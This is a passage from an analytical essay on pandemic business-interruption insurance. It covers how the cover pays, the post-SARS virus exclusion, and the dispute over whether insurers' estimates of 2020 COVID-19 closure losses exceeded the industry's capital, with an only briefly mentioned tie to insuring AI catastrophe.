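# Pandemic business-interruption losses, the limits of insurance capital, and AI catastrophe

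## How business-interruption insurance works and what insurance capital is for

Business-interruption insurance pays a firm the income it loses, and the bills it still has to pay, while it cannot operate. Firms usually buy it together with insurance on their buildings and equipment, and in an ordinary year the claims come from fires, storms and burst pipes. In the spring of 2020, governments closed millions of businesses within a few weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19. Baldwin and Cooper (2020), in *Testimony of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association*, estimated that one month of the resulting losses in the United States exceeded the entire capital of the country's property and casualty insurers, the companies that cover buildings, vehicles, workplace injuries and legal liability. Insurers did not have to pay losses on that scale because most of their policies did not cover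 a pandemic. Even if the policies had covered it, private insurers might have been unable to pay, because the losses struck so many policyholders at once. A catastrophe involving artificial intelligence could present the same problem, or it could differ in ways that make it easier to insure.

### What the policy pays, and when

An imaginary restaurant has sales of $100,000 a month. It spends $30,000 on food and drink, $25,000 on hourly staff and $35,000 on rent, loan payments and the chef's salary, which leaves $10,000 of profit. A kitchen fire then shuts it for two months. It stops buying food and paying hourly staff, but still has to pay the rent, the loan and the chef. Business-interruption cover pays the lost profit plus the expenses that continue, which comes to $45,000 a month, or $90,000 in all. The property part of the policy pays separately for the burnt kitchen. Many policies also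 pay extra expenses, such as hiring a temporary kitchen. The cover lasts only as long as repairs should reasonably take.

Under the standard American wording, business-interruption insurance covers a closure only if "direct physical loss of or damage to property" caused it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts model policies for insurers, publishes that wording, and many insurers use it or something close to it. The condition exists partly because business-interruption insurance began as an add-on to property insurance. It also helps insurers settle claims. A fire has a date and an address, an adjuster can inspect the damage, and the claim ends when the repairs are finished. Without some such condition, an owner could claim for a bad season. In a bulletin that appears in Hinshaw's *State Insurance Commissioners Weigh In On Business Interruption Coverage for COVID-19 Losses*,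 Georgia's insurance commissioner recalled that insurers had tightened the requirement after the attacks of September 11 and Hurricane Sandy.

A restaurant that closes to keep a virus out has probably not suffered a direct physical loss if the building stays habitable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Business Interruption Insurance and COVID-19*, though contamination of the building by the virus might count as one. Lawyers for policyholders read the phrase more broadly. *History of Physical Loss* (2022) traces the word "loss" to an ISO revision meant to cover events such as theft, which deprive the owner of the property's use without altering it. On that reading, a dining room that nobody may enter is also lost, and thousands of firms made some version of this argument in court in 2020.

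Two kinds of extension reach beyond damage to the firm's own premises. Civil-authority cover pays when officials bar access to a business because of damage to somebody else's property nearby; in the standard ISO form, nearby means within a mile. If the building next door burns and the police close the street, the restaurant can claim although its own kitchen is untouched. As JD Supra, a legal news service, explains, the policyholder must connect the order to the damage, which is hard to do when a governor closes every restaurant in a state and nothing has burned. (A related cover, contingent business interruption, pays when damage at a supplier or a customer stops the firm's trade.)

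Disease extensions go further and name infection itself as a cause of loss. They existed before 2020, but few firms had them. Bach (2020), writing for a consumer group, mentions some universities with cover for communicable disease. The French Laundry, a Californian restaurant, sued over a policy that, according to its complaint, expressly covered damage caused by a virus. The law firm Crowell followed the case in its *Insurers' COVID-19 Notepad*. In early 2020 ISO's parent company, Verisk, also released two optional clauses that gave limited cover for closures ordered to stop the coronavirus. Firms had shown little interest in such products. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) notes that a pandemic policy called PathogenRX found few buyers in the years before COVID-19. Baldwin and Cooper blame the price. Their employer had reason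 to stress that explanation, but one would expect weak sales when cover is expensive and most owners have never seen a pandemic close businesses.

### One claim, from the restaurant to the reinsurer

Suppose the restaurant's insurer covers 10,000 restaurants like it, and fires close 50 of them for two months in an average year. Fifty claims of $90,000 come to $4.5 million, or $450 per insured restaurant, which is the *expected loss*. The *premium*, the price of the policy, has to be higher, say $700: $450 for claims, $200 for staff, brokers and other expenses, and $50 as a return to the investors who put up the insurer's capital.

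The policy has a *limit* of $500,000 for lost business income, well above the $90,000 claim. If the restaurant had stayed shut for a full year, it would have lost $540,000, and the owner would have borne the last $40,000. An *exclusion* removes a cause of loss from coverage altogether. A restaurant closed by war or a nuclear accident would normally collect nothing. West Virginia's insurance commissioner, whom Hinshaw also quotes, explained that excluded risks are typically too great for an insurer to cover at an affordable price.

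The insurer pays the restaurant $90,000, but it may recover part of that if it has bought *reinsurance*, which is insurance for insurers. In one common arrangement, a reinsurer takes 30% of every premium and pays 30% of every claim, so it received $210 of this restaurant's $700 premium and now owes the insurer $27,000. In another, the reinsurer pays only when the claims from a single event exceed an agreed amount. If a wildfire closed 40 of the restaurants for two months, the claims would total $3.6 million, and a contract covering losses between $1 million and $5 million would pay the insurer $2.6 million. Insurers call this band of losses a layer. The restaurant's contract is only with its insurer, which owes the full $90,000 even if the reinsurer fails to pay.

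*Capital*, which American insurers call surplus, is an insurer's assets minus its liabilities. It covers losses in years that go worse than expected. Without the reinsurance, if 65 restaurants burned instead of 50, claims would reach $5.85 million. Premiums would bring in only $5 million after expenses, so the remaining $850,000 would come out of capital.

The limits on the insurer's 10,000 policies add up to $5 billion, but holding that much capital would make the policies too expensive. If investors ask for five percentage points a year more than the money earns in safe bonds, $5 billion of capital costs $250 million a year, or $25,000 for each restaurant, on a policy whose expected claims are $450. Capital of $10 million costs $50 per restaurant and is ample for fires, because fires mostly happen independently of one another. Even 100 fires, twice the average, would take only $4 million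 from capital. The insurer therefore holds 0.2% of what it has promised, and customers can afford the policy. An order that closed all 10,000 restaurants for two months would cost the insurer $900 million if the policies covered such closures.

In *Uninsurability of Mass Market Business Continuity Risks from Viral Pandemics*, Hartwig (2020) estimated that American property and casualty insurers had about $800 billion in capital to back about $100 trillion of exposure, or roughly 0.8%. Hartwig wrote the paper with the insurers' trade association, and the $100 trillion is a round estimate. But even if exposure were half as large, capital would still be under 2% of what insurers might in principle owe.

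Most of that $800 billion backs policies on homes, vehicles, injured workers and legal liability. It can also back business policies, because a company that insures restaurants, houses and cars normally pays all their claims from the same capital. Sharing capital makes insurance cheaper, since a bad year for kitchen fires is seldom also a bad year for car crashes, and one dollar can guard against both. But a very large loss on business policies reduces the money available to pay homeowners and injured workers. In a March 2020 statement that Baldwin and Cooper quote, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators work together, warned that insurers might struggle to pay other claims if lawmakers made them cover excluded pandemic losses.

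However, policies share capital only within a single company. An insurer that sells only car insurance owes nothing on another insurer's restaurant policies. State guaranty funds are a limited exception, because they levy solvent insurers when one fails. Hartwig estimated that insurers offering business-interruption cover held significantly less than half of the industry's capital. The $800 billion therefore overstates what could have gone to closed businesses, and even the smaller sum also had to cover other claims.

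### SARS and the virus exclusion

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, spread through parts of Asia in 2002 and 2003 and kept travellers away from hotels. According to the usual account, given in NAIC's *Business Interruption and Business Owner Policy*, SARS caused insurers massive losses, including a $16 million business-interruption payment to the hotel group Mandarin Oriental, and insurers began to exclude viruses and bacteria. ISO drafted a standard exclusion in 2006.

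In July 2006, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) filed a virus exclusion as an endorsement, a page that an insurer can attach to a policy. It removes cover for loss or damage from "any virus, bacterium or other microorganism" that can cause illness, and it applies to business-income and civil-authority cover as well as to the building. ISO proposed that it take effect on 1 January 2007, but ISO's forms are advisory, so each insurer decided whether to use it.

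The reasons ISO gave at the time had less to do with SARS than later accounts suggest. *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006) mentioned SARS once, in a list with rotavirus, avian flu, legionella and anthrax. The standard policy already excluded pollution, including contamination, but some courts read that exclusion narrowly, and Podoshen expected policyholders to try to stretch their cover in a pandemic. Podoshen also wrote that property policies had "not been a source of recovery" for such losses. Another drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed a similar exclusion that November with a possible avian flu pandemic in mind (Insurance Journal, 2006).

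Lawyers for policyholders reject the claim that property insurance had never paid virus claims. Miller, Lewis and Kozak (2022) argue that insurers did pay for SARS and that the drafting bodies wrote the exclusion as a result. The restaurant chain California Pizza Kitchen (2023), together with others, made much the same argument to California's Supreme Court in a brief opposing the insurer Vigilant in another policyholder's case. If insurers had paid virus claims under the ordinary wording, then a virus can cause "physical loss", and a firm whose policy lacked the exclusion has a good case. If they had not, the exclusion only spelled out what the policy already meant. The Mandarin Oriental payment is hard to reconcile with Podoshen's statement. But a hotel group in Asia may well have had a disease extension or other wording that American restaurants never had, so the payment is weak evidence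 about the standard American form. Most likely, SARS showed insurers the danger and avian flu gave them the immediate reason to act.

By 2020 most policies had an exclusion of this kind. NAIC (2020) collected figures from insurers, including the 50 largest in the commercial market, and counted nearly 8 million policies with business-interruption cover in force at the end of 2019. Some 83% of them excluded viruses, disease or pandemics, and 98% required physical loss, though insurers could estimate these percentages where they had no exact count. The percentages also give every policy equal weight, whatever its size. Firms with more than 500 employees held only 2% of the policies, but one of theirs can have a limit hundreds of times a café's, and Bach notes that some large firms had cover without a virus exclusion. So the share of insured value not subject to these exclusions could have been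 well above or below 17%. Even a regulator could be surprised by how common the exclusions had become. Mike Kreidler, Washington State's insurance commissioner, said in Bloomberg Law's *Insurance Policies Stacked Against Covid-19 Claims* that before the epidemic he had not been sure how seriously insurers had taken the lesson of SARS.

### Economic loss and insured loss

The *economic loss* from an event is everything people and firms lose because of it, insured or not. The *insured loss* is the part that insurance policies pay, and the difference between the two is the *protection gap*. In the restaurant fire, the insurer pays $90,000 for the interruption. The restaurant's claim doesn't include the $50,000 in wages that hourly staff lose over the two months, or the profit that suppliers lose on $60,000 of orders. But most of the diners eat elsewhere, so rival restaurants gain some of what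 this one loses. When every dining room in the country closes, that offset largely disappears, although supermarkets gain some of the business.

The gap between losses and insurance payouts was very large in the pandemic. In June 2020 the World Bank forecast that world output would fall by 5.2% that year, or more than $4.5 trillion. Schanz and colleagues, writing for an association of insurance companies that October, expected business-interruption policies to pay $20–40 billion, less than 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because both numbers were forecasts. Schanz and colleagues also acknowledge that lost output is an imperfect proxy for businesses' losses and that government support made up some of what firms lost. They caution against treating the whole gap as a failure of insurance, because firms sensibly carry some risks themselves and no insurer could cover some losses at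 a price customers would pay.

A comparison of pandemic losses with insurers' capital can therefore use at least three measures of loss: the income that all businesses lost, the income lost by businesses with business-interruption cover, or the amount that their policies obliged insurers to pay. Baldwin and Cooper's claim about a single month uses the first, which includes firms that had never bought the cover. They also give figures for the second, but only for small firms. The third was far smaller than either because of the exclusions and the physical-damage requirement.

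## The insurers' case that pandemic losses exceeded the industry's capital

In March 2020, lawmakers in New Jersey proposed making insurers pay for coronavirus closures whatever their policies said, and Massachusetts and Ohio soon had similar proposals. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the trade group that employed Baldwin and Cooper, published its loss estimates while fighting these bills. *Covid-19 BI losses for small firms could hit $383bn per month* (Gallin, 2020) reported the first estimate on 27 March, which was that firms with 100 or fewer employees could be losing $220–383 billion a month. All American home, car and business insurers together had about $800 billion of capital.

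APCIA argued that if states passed the bills, which would cancel the virus exclusion and the physical-damage requirement, nearly every insured business that had closed would have a valid claim at once. The claims would grow for as long as the closures lasted. Insurers had collected no premium for them, so most of the money would have to come out of capital. Small firms' claims alone would use up all of that capital within two or three months, including the part that backs insurance on homes and injured workers. The argument did not depend on whether insurers owed this money under the policies as written, and APCIA maintained that they mostly did not.

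### The bills

By early May seven states had bills of this kind, according to a count by AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, in *Pandemic BI Bills Pose Existential Threat to Insurance Industry* (2020). Most of the bills covered firms with fewer than 150 employees, and New York's went up to 250. The bills were retroactive and would have changed policies that insurers had already priced and sold.

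Many of the bills let insurers ask the state for reimbursement. AM Best, in *Two Months of Retroactive Business Interruption Coverage* (2020), pointed out that the state would get this money back by charging insurers in proportion to their market share. This would have given some relief to an insurer with unusually heavy claims, but it would not have added capital to the industry as a whole.

The estimates had some effect on lawmakers. In Washington, D.C., council members discussed APCIA's figure in the spring, and the council's chairman withdrew a similar plan in early May after members said they feared insolvent insurers and a long court fight (*Insurers' Estimates of Coronavirus Business Interruption Claims Questioned*, a Reuters story in Claims Journal, 2020). By June the New Jersey bill had stalled too, and its sponsor, Roy Freiman, was waiting for the industry to suggest something "between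 100% denial and insolvency". APCIA wanted the federal government to pay instead, and Carrier Management, a trade magazine, reported that it supported a federal fund to give businesses immediate financial help.

So APCIA had a strong interest in a high estimate. The estimate might still be right, and APCIA disclosed enough of its method for an outsider to check part of it.

### What APCIA counted

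On 7 April APCIA raised its estimate for small firms to $255–431 billion a month, in a statement reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *American Property Casualty Insurance Association Releases New Business Interruption Analysis* (2020). Three weeks later it added an estimate of $393–668 billion for firms with fewer than 500 employees. A footnote to that release, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis*, lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Insurance Services Office, S&P Global and the *Houston Chronicle* among its data sources. In May Baldwin and Cooper gave figures of $1–1.1 trillion a month for American businesses of every size and $52–223 billion for firms with fewer than 100 employees that had bought some business-interruption cover.

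The fullest account of the method is a note under a chart in Hartwig, Gordon and Eisenhuth's *Consumer Behavior, the Macroeconomy, and the Uninsurability of Pandemic-Related Business Income Losses* (2021). APCIA assumed that lawmakers had voided the exclusions and removed the damage requirement. It then added up each closed firm's lost profit, payroll and benefits, and extra expenses. In the estimate, the average firm had sales of $2 million a year, a profit margin of 7%, and non-wage benefits 25% below the national average. According to Claims Journal, APCIA also assumed that 60% to 90% of firms with fewer than 100 employees had closed completely or substantially.

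If $255 billion is the loss with 60% of small firms affected and $431 billion is the loss with 90% affected, the loss with all of them affected would be roughly $425 billion based on the first figure and $479 billion based on the second. The share of firms affected therefore explains most of the width of the range, but APCIA must also have varied something else by about 13%. The figures for firms with fewer than 500 employees show almost the same pattern, so APCIA probably built both ranges the same way.

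A profit margin of 7% on sales of $2 million is $140,000 a year, or about $11,700 a month. APCIA's note does not give the number of firms, but the association presumably counted only the roughly six million that have employees. It can't have used the 30 million small businesses that its president, David Sampson, mentioned in March, because with average sales of $2 million they would sell $60 trillion of goods and services a year, nearly three times the country's gross domestic product (GDP). If all six million firms closed, they would lose about $70 billion of profit a month, around 15% of the full-closure totals above. On this reconstruction, most of the estimate is payroll, benefits and extra expenses.

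Payroll therefore has a large effect on the size of a claim. The imaginary restaurant stopped paying its hourly staff after the fire, so its claim left out their wages. If many closed firms did the same in 2020, their claims would have been smaller than their normal payroll suggests. But a firm that kept its staff on to reopen quickly could have claimed their wages.

The range for firms that had bought cover, $52–223 billion, also depends on their assumed share of the losses. Its lower end is 20% of the corresponding figure for all small firms and its upper end is 52%, so APCIA seems to have assumed that between a fifth and a half of the losses fell on firms with cover. About 40% of small firms had it, according to the Insurance Information Institute, an industry-funded body that Claims Journal cites. Applying 40% to the main range gives $102–172 billion a month. Insured firms' true share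 of the losses may have been higher than 40%, because a firm with 80 employees is probably more likely to buy cover than a firm with three, and it loses more when it closes.

Hartwig defended the widest estimate, which included firms without cover, by writing that some states had proposed to pay businesses whether or not they had bought it. But the bills that AM Best described would have overridden the terms of existing policies, so they would not have applied to firms with no policy. The relevant range for those bills is $52–223 billion, though one objection is that many firms with cover would not have lost this much.

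### How long the capital would last

Dividing the surplus by the monthly loss gives the number of months until the money runs out.

| Losses counted | Loss per month | Surplus compared | Months until exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| APCIA, firms with up to 100 employees, March estimate | $220–383 billion | $800 billion | 2.1–3.6 |
| APCIA, firms with fewer than 100 employees, April estimate | $255–431 billion | $800 billion | 1.9–3.1 |
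| APCIA, firms with fewer than 500 employees | $393–668 billion | $800 billion | 1.2–2.0 |
| APCIA, firms with fewer than 100 employees that had cover | $52–223 billion | $800 billion | 3.6–15.4 |
| APCIA, all firms | $1–1.1 trillion | $800 billion | 0.7–0.8 |
| AM Best, firms with fewer than 100 employees, insured part | $150–200 billion | $633 billion | 3.2–4.2 |

Hartwig wrote that the losses of small firms with cover could exhaust the surplus "in as few as 3.6 months". That is correct for the upper end of the range of estimated losses, but at the lower end the surplus would last more than 15 months, a figure Hartwig left out. If 40% of the losses fell on firms with cover, the surplus would last roughly five to eight months.

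The calculation also assumes that losses continue at the same rate every month. Gron and Tsvetkov (2020), two consultants at AlixPartners, used a fixed period instead. By the end of April, several states were halfway through a second month of restrictions, so the consultants multiplied APCIA's small-firm range by one and a half and got $383–647 billion. Even if the closures had ended then, a bill requiring insurers to pay all small firms for their losses would have cost the industry 48% to 81% of its surplus.

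The estimate of $1 trillion a month in losses for all firms is a ceiling at best. Hartwig's figures imply a GDP of about $22 trillion a year, or $1.9 trillion a month. Since wages and profits make up most of GDP, a loss that large would mean that more than half of the American economy had stopped. The claim that one month of losses exceeded the industry's capital depends on this estimate, but the small-firm figures can support the claim that a few months of losses would have done so.

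In 2021 Hartwig and colleagues equated the one-third fall in GDP in the second quarter of 2020 with $7 trillion of economic activity, nearly eight times the surplus. But the one-third is an annualised rate, meaning how far GDP would fall if it kept shrinking at the same pace for a year. GDP fell by about a tenth during the quarter itself, or roughly $500 billion, which is less than the surplus and hard to reconcile with business losses of $1 trillion a month.

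APCIA's capital figure has problems, some of which make insurers' finances look stronger than they were. Baldwin and Cooper reported that falling markets had already cost property and casualty insurers $87 billion of surplus, and that insurers expected to pay $40–80 billion for COVID-19 losses other than business interruption. APCIA nevertheless used $800 billion in both March and May. If that figure reflected neither amount, about $630–670 billion was left for closed businesses, and the April small-firm losses would have exhausted it in roughly 1.5 to 2.5 months.

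*Preserving Small Business in the Aftermath of the Coronavirus Catastrophe*, by Kousky, Collier and colleagues, compares the losses with insurers' assets instead of their capital. It puts APCIA's $220–431 billion a month at 10% to 20% of the assets of American property and casualty insurers. This implies assets of about $2.2 trillion, which is consistent with APCIA's arithmetic. The losses look much smaller against assets, but capital is the better measure of what insurers could afford to lose, because they owe roughly $1.4 trillion of those assets to other people, including policyholders with open claims. An insurer could use that money to pay restaurants for a while, but then it couldn't pay the people it already owed.

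### AM Best's estimate

Most of the other figures in circulation were versions of APCIA's, but AM Best made its own calculation. According to an analyst's summary in InsuranceNewsNet's *P&C Insurers*, AM Best put the total loss of firms with fewer than 100 employees at $294 billion a month, towards the lower end of APCIA's range, and expected the bills to make insurers pay $150–200 billion of that. Insurers would therefore have borne about half to two thirds of the losses, a larger share than APCIA seems to have assumed.

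AM Best then estimated the effect of two months of closure. Claims would total $300–400 billion, or 47% to 63% of the $633 billion of surplus it considered exposed. AM Best published a smaller fall in surplus, 37% to 50%, because it allowed for the tax insurers save when they lose money. Applying the 21% US corporate tax rate reproduces its percentages almost exactly. The allowance may be generous, since an insurer gets the full benefit only if it has enough taxable profit to offset the loss.

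AM Best and Hartwig disagree about how much capital stood behind business-interruption policies. AM Best's $633 billion is 79% of APCIA's $800 billion, whereas Hartwig put the share at less than half. The difference is probably due to which insurers they counted. AM Best included reinsurers, as well as home and car insurers that also sell some package policies to businesses. If a large car insurer sells a few policies to shops, AM Best counts its whole surplus. That seems right, since all of a company's policies share its capital. AM Best also states which insurers it included, while Hartwig does not. If Hartwig is right, though, less than $400 billion was available, and the April small-firm losses would have used it up in about 0.9 to 1.6 months.

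A loss of half the industry's capital would have fallen unevenly across insurers. AM Best thought those that concentrate on small and medium-sized businesses were most at risk. Some of them could have failed while large car insurers remained sound. Insurers would also have been in trouble well before their capital ran out, because AM Best expected to cut many of their credit ratings by several notches. Many business customers and lenders insist on a highly rated insurer, so a company with a much lower rating can lose customers while it can still pay claims.

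In May the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members regulate insurers around the world, also warned that retroactive cover "could create material solvency risks". The passage that Baldwin and Cooper quote gives no estimate, so it supports the insurers' general argument more than any particular figure.

### Comparisons with premium

APCIA also compared the losses with insurers' premiums, which produces larger ratios. In early April, according to the InsuranceNewsNet text, it put losses of $255–431 billion a month at 43 to 72 times commercial property premiums, which were $71 billion a year, or about $6 billion a month. Later that month APCIA gave the multiple as "50 to 100". Its estimate of losses was the same, but it had switched to a narrower set of premiums, worth $4.5 billion a month. The $1 trillion for all firms is more than 200 times that amount.

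Capital is a *stock*, the amount insurers have at a given moment, so comparing losses with it shows whether insurers could pay them. Premium is a *flow* that comes in over a month or a year, and most of it goes out again as claims and expenses. Comparing losses with premium shows how far the price of the policies fell short of covering the new losses. A loss can be many times one month's premium without threatening an insurer. For example, a single wildfire that closed 40 restaurants cost the imaginary restaurant insurer $3.6 million, six times its monthly premium of about $580,000, but its capital could easily absorb that.

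The mismatch between losses and premiums is clearest in New York. Baldwin and Cooper estimated that firms there with up to 250 employees, the limit in the state's bill, were losing $25–42 billion a month, whether or not they were insured. Premiums for all commercial insurance in the state were slightly more than $27 billion in 2019. One month of losses could therefore have cost about as much as insurers had collected in a year on all commercial policies, including those unrelated to closures.

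### The worldwide comparison

Schanz and colleagues, writing for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, made both comparisons for the whole world. They started from the World Bank's forecast of $4.5 trillion in lost output. Property and casualty insurers worldwide collect about $1.6 trillion in premiums a year, according to the consultancy McKinsey, and hold about $1.6 trillion in capital, by the association's own estimate. The forecast loss was therefore 2.8 times the insurers' capital and 2.8 times their annual premiums.

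Business-interruption insurance brings in only a small part of that premium. Schanz and colleagues estimated that it accounts for 20% to 25% of the $115 billion in worldwide commercial property premiums, or roughly $25–30 billion a year. Dividing $4.5 trillion by $30 billion gives their best-known result, that insurers would need 150 years of business-interruption premiums to pay for one year of the pandemic.

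The 150-year figure assumes that insurers pay no claims for fires or floods in the meantime, and it compares the whole economy's lost output with premiums from firms that mostly bought cover for physical damage. It also doesn't show what pandemic cover would cost. According to Schanz and colleagues, industry experts expect a major pandemic once every 30 to 40 years. If each one cost $4.5 trillion, the expected loss would be $113–150 billion a year, about four or five times what businesses now pay for business-interruption insurance. The greater difficulty is that a pandemic could come before insurers had collected enough premiums. If it came in the fifth year, they would have collected at most $750 billion, and the other $3.75 trillion would have to come from capital they do not have.

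Schanz and colleagues wrote that a global lockdown would exhaust the $1.6 trillion of capital "after a few months". If the $4.5 trillion of lost output were spread evenly over the year, this would take roughly four months, though lost output is an imperfect proxy for businesses' losses. Gordon (2021), in *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk*, told a Senate subcommittee that businesses worldwide had lost more than $1.7 trillion of revenue a month, compared with business-interruption premiums of $2.5 billion a month. The revenue figure is an OECD estimate for a month of strict confinement. Lost revenue overstates insurance claims even more than lost output does, as with the imaginary restaurant, whose claim was less than half of its lost sales.

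Neither the worldwide figure of $1.6 trillion nor the American figure of $800 billion includes the capital of life insurers. That omission is reasonable for business-interruption claims, because life insurers do not sell the cover and their capital backs promises to other customers, some of whom were also claiming because of the pandemic. The American figure presumably makes up about half of the worldwide one, so adding them together would count the same money twice. Comparing the world's $4.5 trillion of lost output with America's $800 billion would also be wrong, because insurers elsewhere would have faced most of those losses.

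## The critics' case that the estimates overstated the insurers' exposure

In June 2020 Reuters examined the estimate that APCIA had been giving to lawmakers, $255–431 billion a month for firms with fewer than 100 employees, and suggested that the real bill "may not be so onerous". The article, which Claims Journal carried on 12 June, cited two professors of insurance. Lawrence Powell, of the University of Alabama, estimated that insurers could owe at most $120 billion a month. Tyler Leverty, of the University of Wisconsin, thought that if APCIA had counted only businesses whose policies did not exclude pandemics, the total "would be in the millions per month".

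The two professors estimated different things. Powell left out firms without business-interruption cover and assumed that all the others could claim. Leverty also left out firms whose policies excluded pandemics, which is the right approach if lawmakers do not change the policies.

### Powell's $120 billion a month

Powell assumed that half of small firms had cover, so his figure implies total small-firm losses of about $240 billion a month, just below the bottom of APCIA's range. If only 40% had cover, the same losses would produce claims of $96 billion a month. Powell called his number a "ballpark" and said APCIA had better data. He repeated it in Business Alabama's *Pandemic Policy Provisions*, again without explaining how he reached it. According to that article, APCIA had worked from Powell's estimates, which is hard to believe. APCIA cited public data as its source, and it declined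 to comment on Powell's analysis when Reuters asked.

Most of the disagreement disappears when both sides count the same firms. Reuters described APCIA's range as a worst case in which every small firm with cover could claim, but the range also included firms that had no policy at all. The insurers' side had already published a lower figure for firms with cover. In April Sean Kevelighan, who ran the Insurance Information Institute, put the cost at roughly $150 billion a month for insured small and medium-sized firms and nearly $380 billion with uninsured firms included, as InsuranceNewsNet's *III* (2020) records. The first number is about 40% of $383 billion, the top of APCIA's March range. *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an American research group with members in finance and academia, takes 30–40% of APCIA's April range and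 gets $76.5–172.4 billion. Powell's maximum falls within both that range and the $52–223 billion that Baldwin and Cooper gave Congress for insured small firms.

So Reuters was right that the headline figure overstated what insurers could owe. But paying $120 billion a month would still use up $800 billion of capital in 6.7 months, and insurers may have had less capital available. ALIRT Insurance Research's *Business Interruption Coverage Disputes* (2020) started from a surplus of $860 billion at the end of 2019 and estimated, using "very rough math", that only half of it backed commercial policies. At the same monthly rate, that $430 billion would last 3.6 months.

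Insurers would have run short of cash sooner. AlixPartners' *Potential COVID-19 business interruption insurance claims in context* (2020), by Gron and Tsvetkov, puts their cash and short-term investments at $104 billion at the end of 2018. One month of claims at Powell's figure would have exceeded that, so insurers would have had to sell bonds and shares while markets were weak. Powell disputed APCIA's number but agreed with its conclusion. He thought the industry could not pay $120 billion a month, and he told Claims Journal that even half as much would be "disastrous".

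### Which policies could have paid

When the argument began, nobody had good figures on business-interruption cover, because insurers do not report its premiums or claims separately in their accounts. In May 2020 the state regulators therefore sent insurers a *data call*, a compulsory request for information. NAIC counted nearly 8 million policies. Firms with 100 or fewer employees held 90% of them, or about 7.2 million, and firms with 101 to 500 employees held 8%. In March APCIA had warned of 30 million possible claims from small businesses, about four times the number of policies they held.

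The count is also a problem for the critics. Small businesses held 7.2 million of these policies, but the United States has only about six million firms with employees. Landlords and self-employed people must have held many of the policies, and some firms probably had several. Even so, 7.2 million seems too many if only 40% of small employers had cover. The 40% figure may be too low for the firms that lost most, in which case Powell's assumption of one half is more accurate.

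Leverty's "millions" depends on the policy terms. Of the policies in the data call, 17% had no exclusion for viruses or pandemics and 2% did not require physical loss. The table applies these shares to APCIA's April range, assuming that 40% of the losses fell on firms with cover and that every policy accounted for the same amount of loss. The last row also assumes that policies lacking one of the two terms were no more likely than other policies to lack the second.

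| Who can claim | Claims per month | Two months, as a share of $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All small firms, with or without cover | $255–431 billion | 64–108% |
| Small firms with cover | $102–172 billion | 26–43% |
| Those whose policies had no virus exclusion | $17–29 billion | 4–7% |
| Those whose policies did not require physical loss | $2–3.4 billion | 0.5–0.9% |
| Those whose policies had neither term | $0.35–0.59 billion | about 0.1% |

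Leverty spoke only of policies without explicit exclusions for pandemics. Taken literally, that describes the third row, which comes to tens of billions of dollars a month. His "millions" is right only if the physical-loss requirement also blocks claims from firms whose policies did not exclude viruses. In that case the last row applies, at $350–590 million a month. That row's assumption could easily be wrong, because a firm that negotiated its own wording may have removed both terms at once. But no more than 2% of policies can have lacked both, so the fourth row is the upper limit.

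The third row shows the outcome policyholders' lawyers sought in 2020. Wagner's Shoes for Kids, a shop in Alabama, had to close in the weeks before Easter, its most profitable time of year. Its lawyer told Business Alabama that the insurer used a virus exclusion in some policies but not in this one, so the shop's case depended on whether closure counted as a physical loss. If every court had agreed that it did, two months of claims from small firms with similar policies would have cost insurers $35–59 billion. They paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of September 11, according to AlixPartners. The bill would have been painful but insurers could have paid it, although the table leaves out large firms, some of which had big policies without a virus exclusion.

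### How many firms closed, and for how long

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation multiplies APCIA's monthly range by 12, which gives $3.06–5.17 trillion a year. The World Bank forecast that the whole world would lose about $4.5 trillion of output in 2020. American firms with fewer than 100 employees, the group APCIA's range covers, cannot have lost that much.

However, APCIA did not claim that its monthly figure would hold for a year. The Committee notes that the estimate dates from the start of the pandemic, when losses were probably much higher than later. World output is also a net figure, so supermarkets' extra sales offset restaurants' lost sales. The annual total therefore shows that losses could not have continued at APCIA's rate, but the rate could still have been right for April 2020.

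At APCIA's rate, small firms would have lost $765 billion to $1.3 trillion between April and June. American output fell by roughly $500 billion in that quarter, including the losses of large companies. For both figures to be right, other businesses would have had to gain at least $265 billion. Some did gain, but too little to make up the difference. In March 2020, food and drink shops sold 28% more than a year earlier, but clothing shops sold only half as much as before, and retail sales as a whole were down 6.2%.

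The most likely source of the error is APCIA's assumption that 60% to 90% of small firms had closed completely or substantially. When MetLife and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed small businesses at the beginning of April, 25% had closed temporarily, and 40% of the rest expected to do so within two weeks. If they had all been right, 55% would have been closed by the middle of the month, which is close to APCIA's lower figure. In the early May survey, however, only 29% had closed temporarily in the previous two weeks. Facebook and the Small Business Roundtable found 31% in a separate survey in April. Every state had eased its restrictions by early June, about two months after most restrictions began.

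APCIA's own figures imply a loss of roughly $425–479 billion a month if every small firm had closed. Over a year that would be about a quarter of American output, which is believable for firms of this size. With 29% of them closed, the loss would have been $123–139 billion a month, or $370–417 billion over the quarter, which is no more than the fall in output. If firms with cover had borne 40% of that loss, claims would have been $49–56 billion a month even with every exclusion cancelled. The industry's $800 billion would have covered claims for 14 to 16 months.

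This is probably too low, because the surveys counted only firms that had shut. A restaurant that sold a few takeaway meals counted as open but may have lost most of its income. Daniel Miles, a lawyer for policyholders, argued in Business Alabama that a business left with 20–25% of its trade had also suffered an interruption. APCIA's word "substantially" would have included such firms. The true share was therefore probably between 29% and 60%, and nothing in the surveys supports 90%.

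### Why lost output is a poor guide to claims

Many comparisons of pandemic losses with insurers' capital, including the Geneva Association's, use lost output because economists measure it quickly and for every country. An insurance claim can be much smaller than the output lost, and is sometimes larger.

Suppose a government order closes the imaginary restaurant for two months. Its customers spend $200,000 less there. If they save all of it, and nobody produces the food they would have eaten, output falls by about $200,000. The restaurant's own loss is $90,000, as it was after the fire. Its suppliers also lose income, but the order hasn't closed them, and an ordinary policy would pay them nothing.

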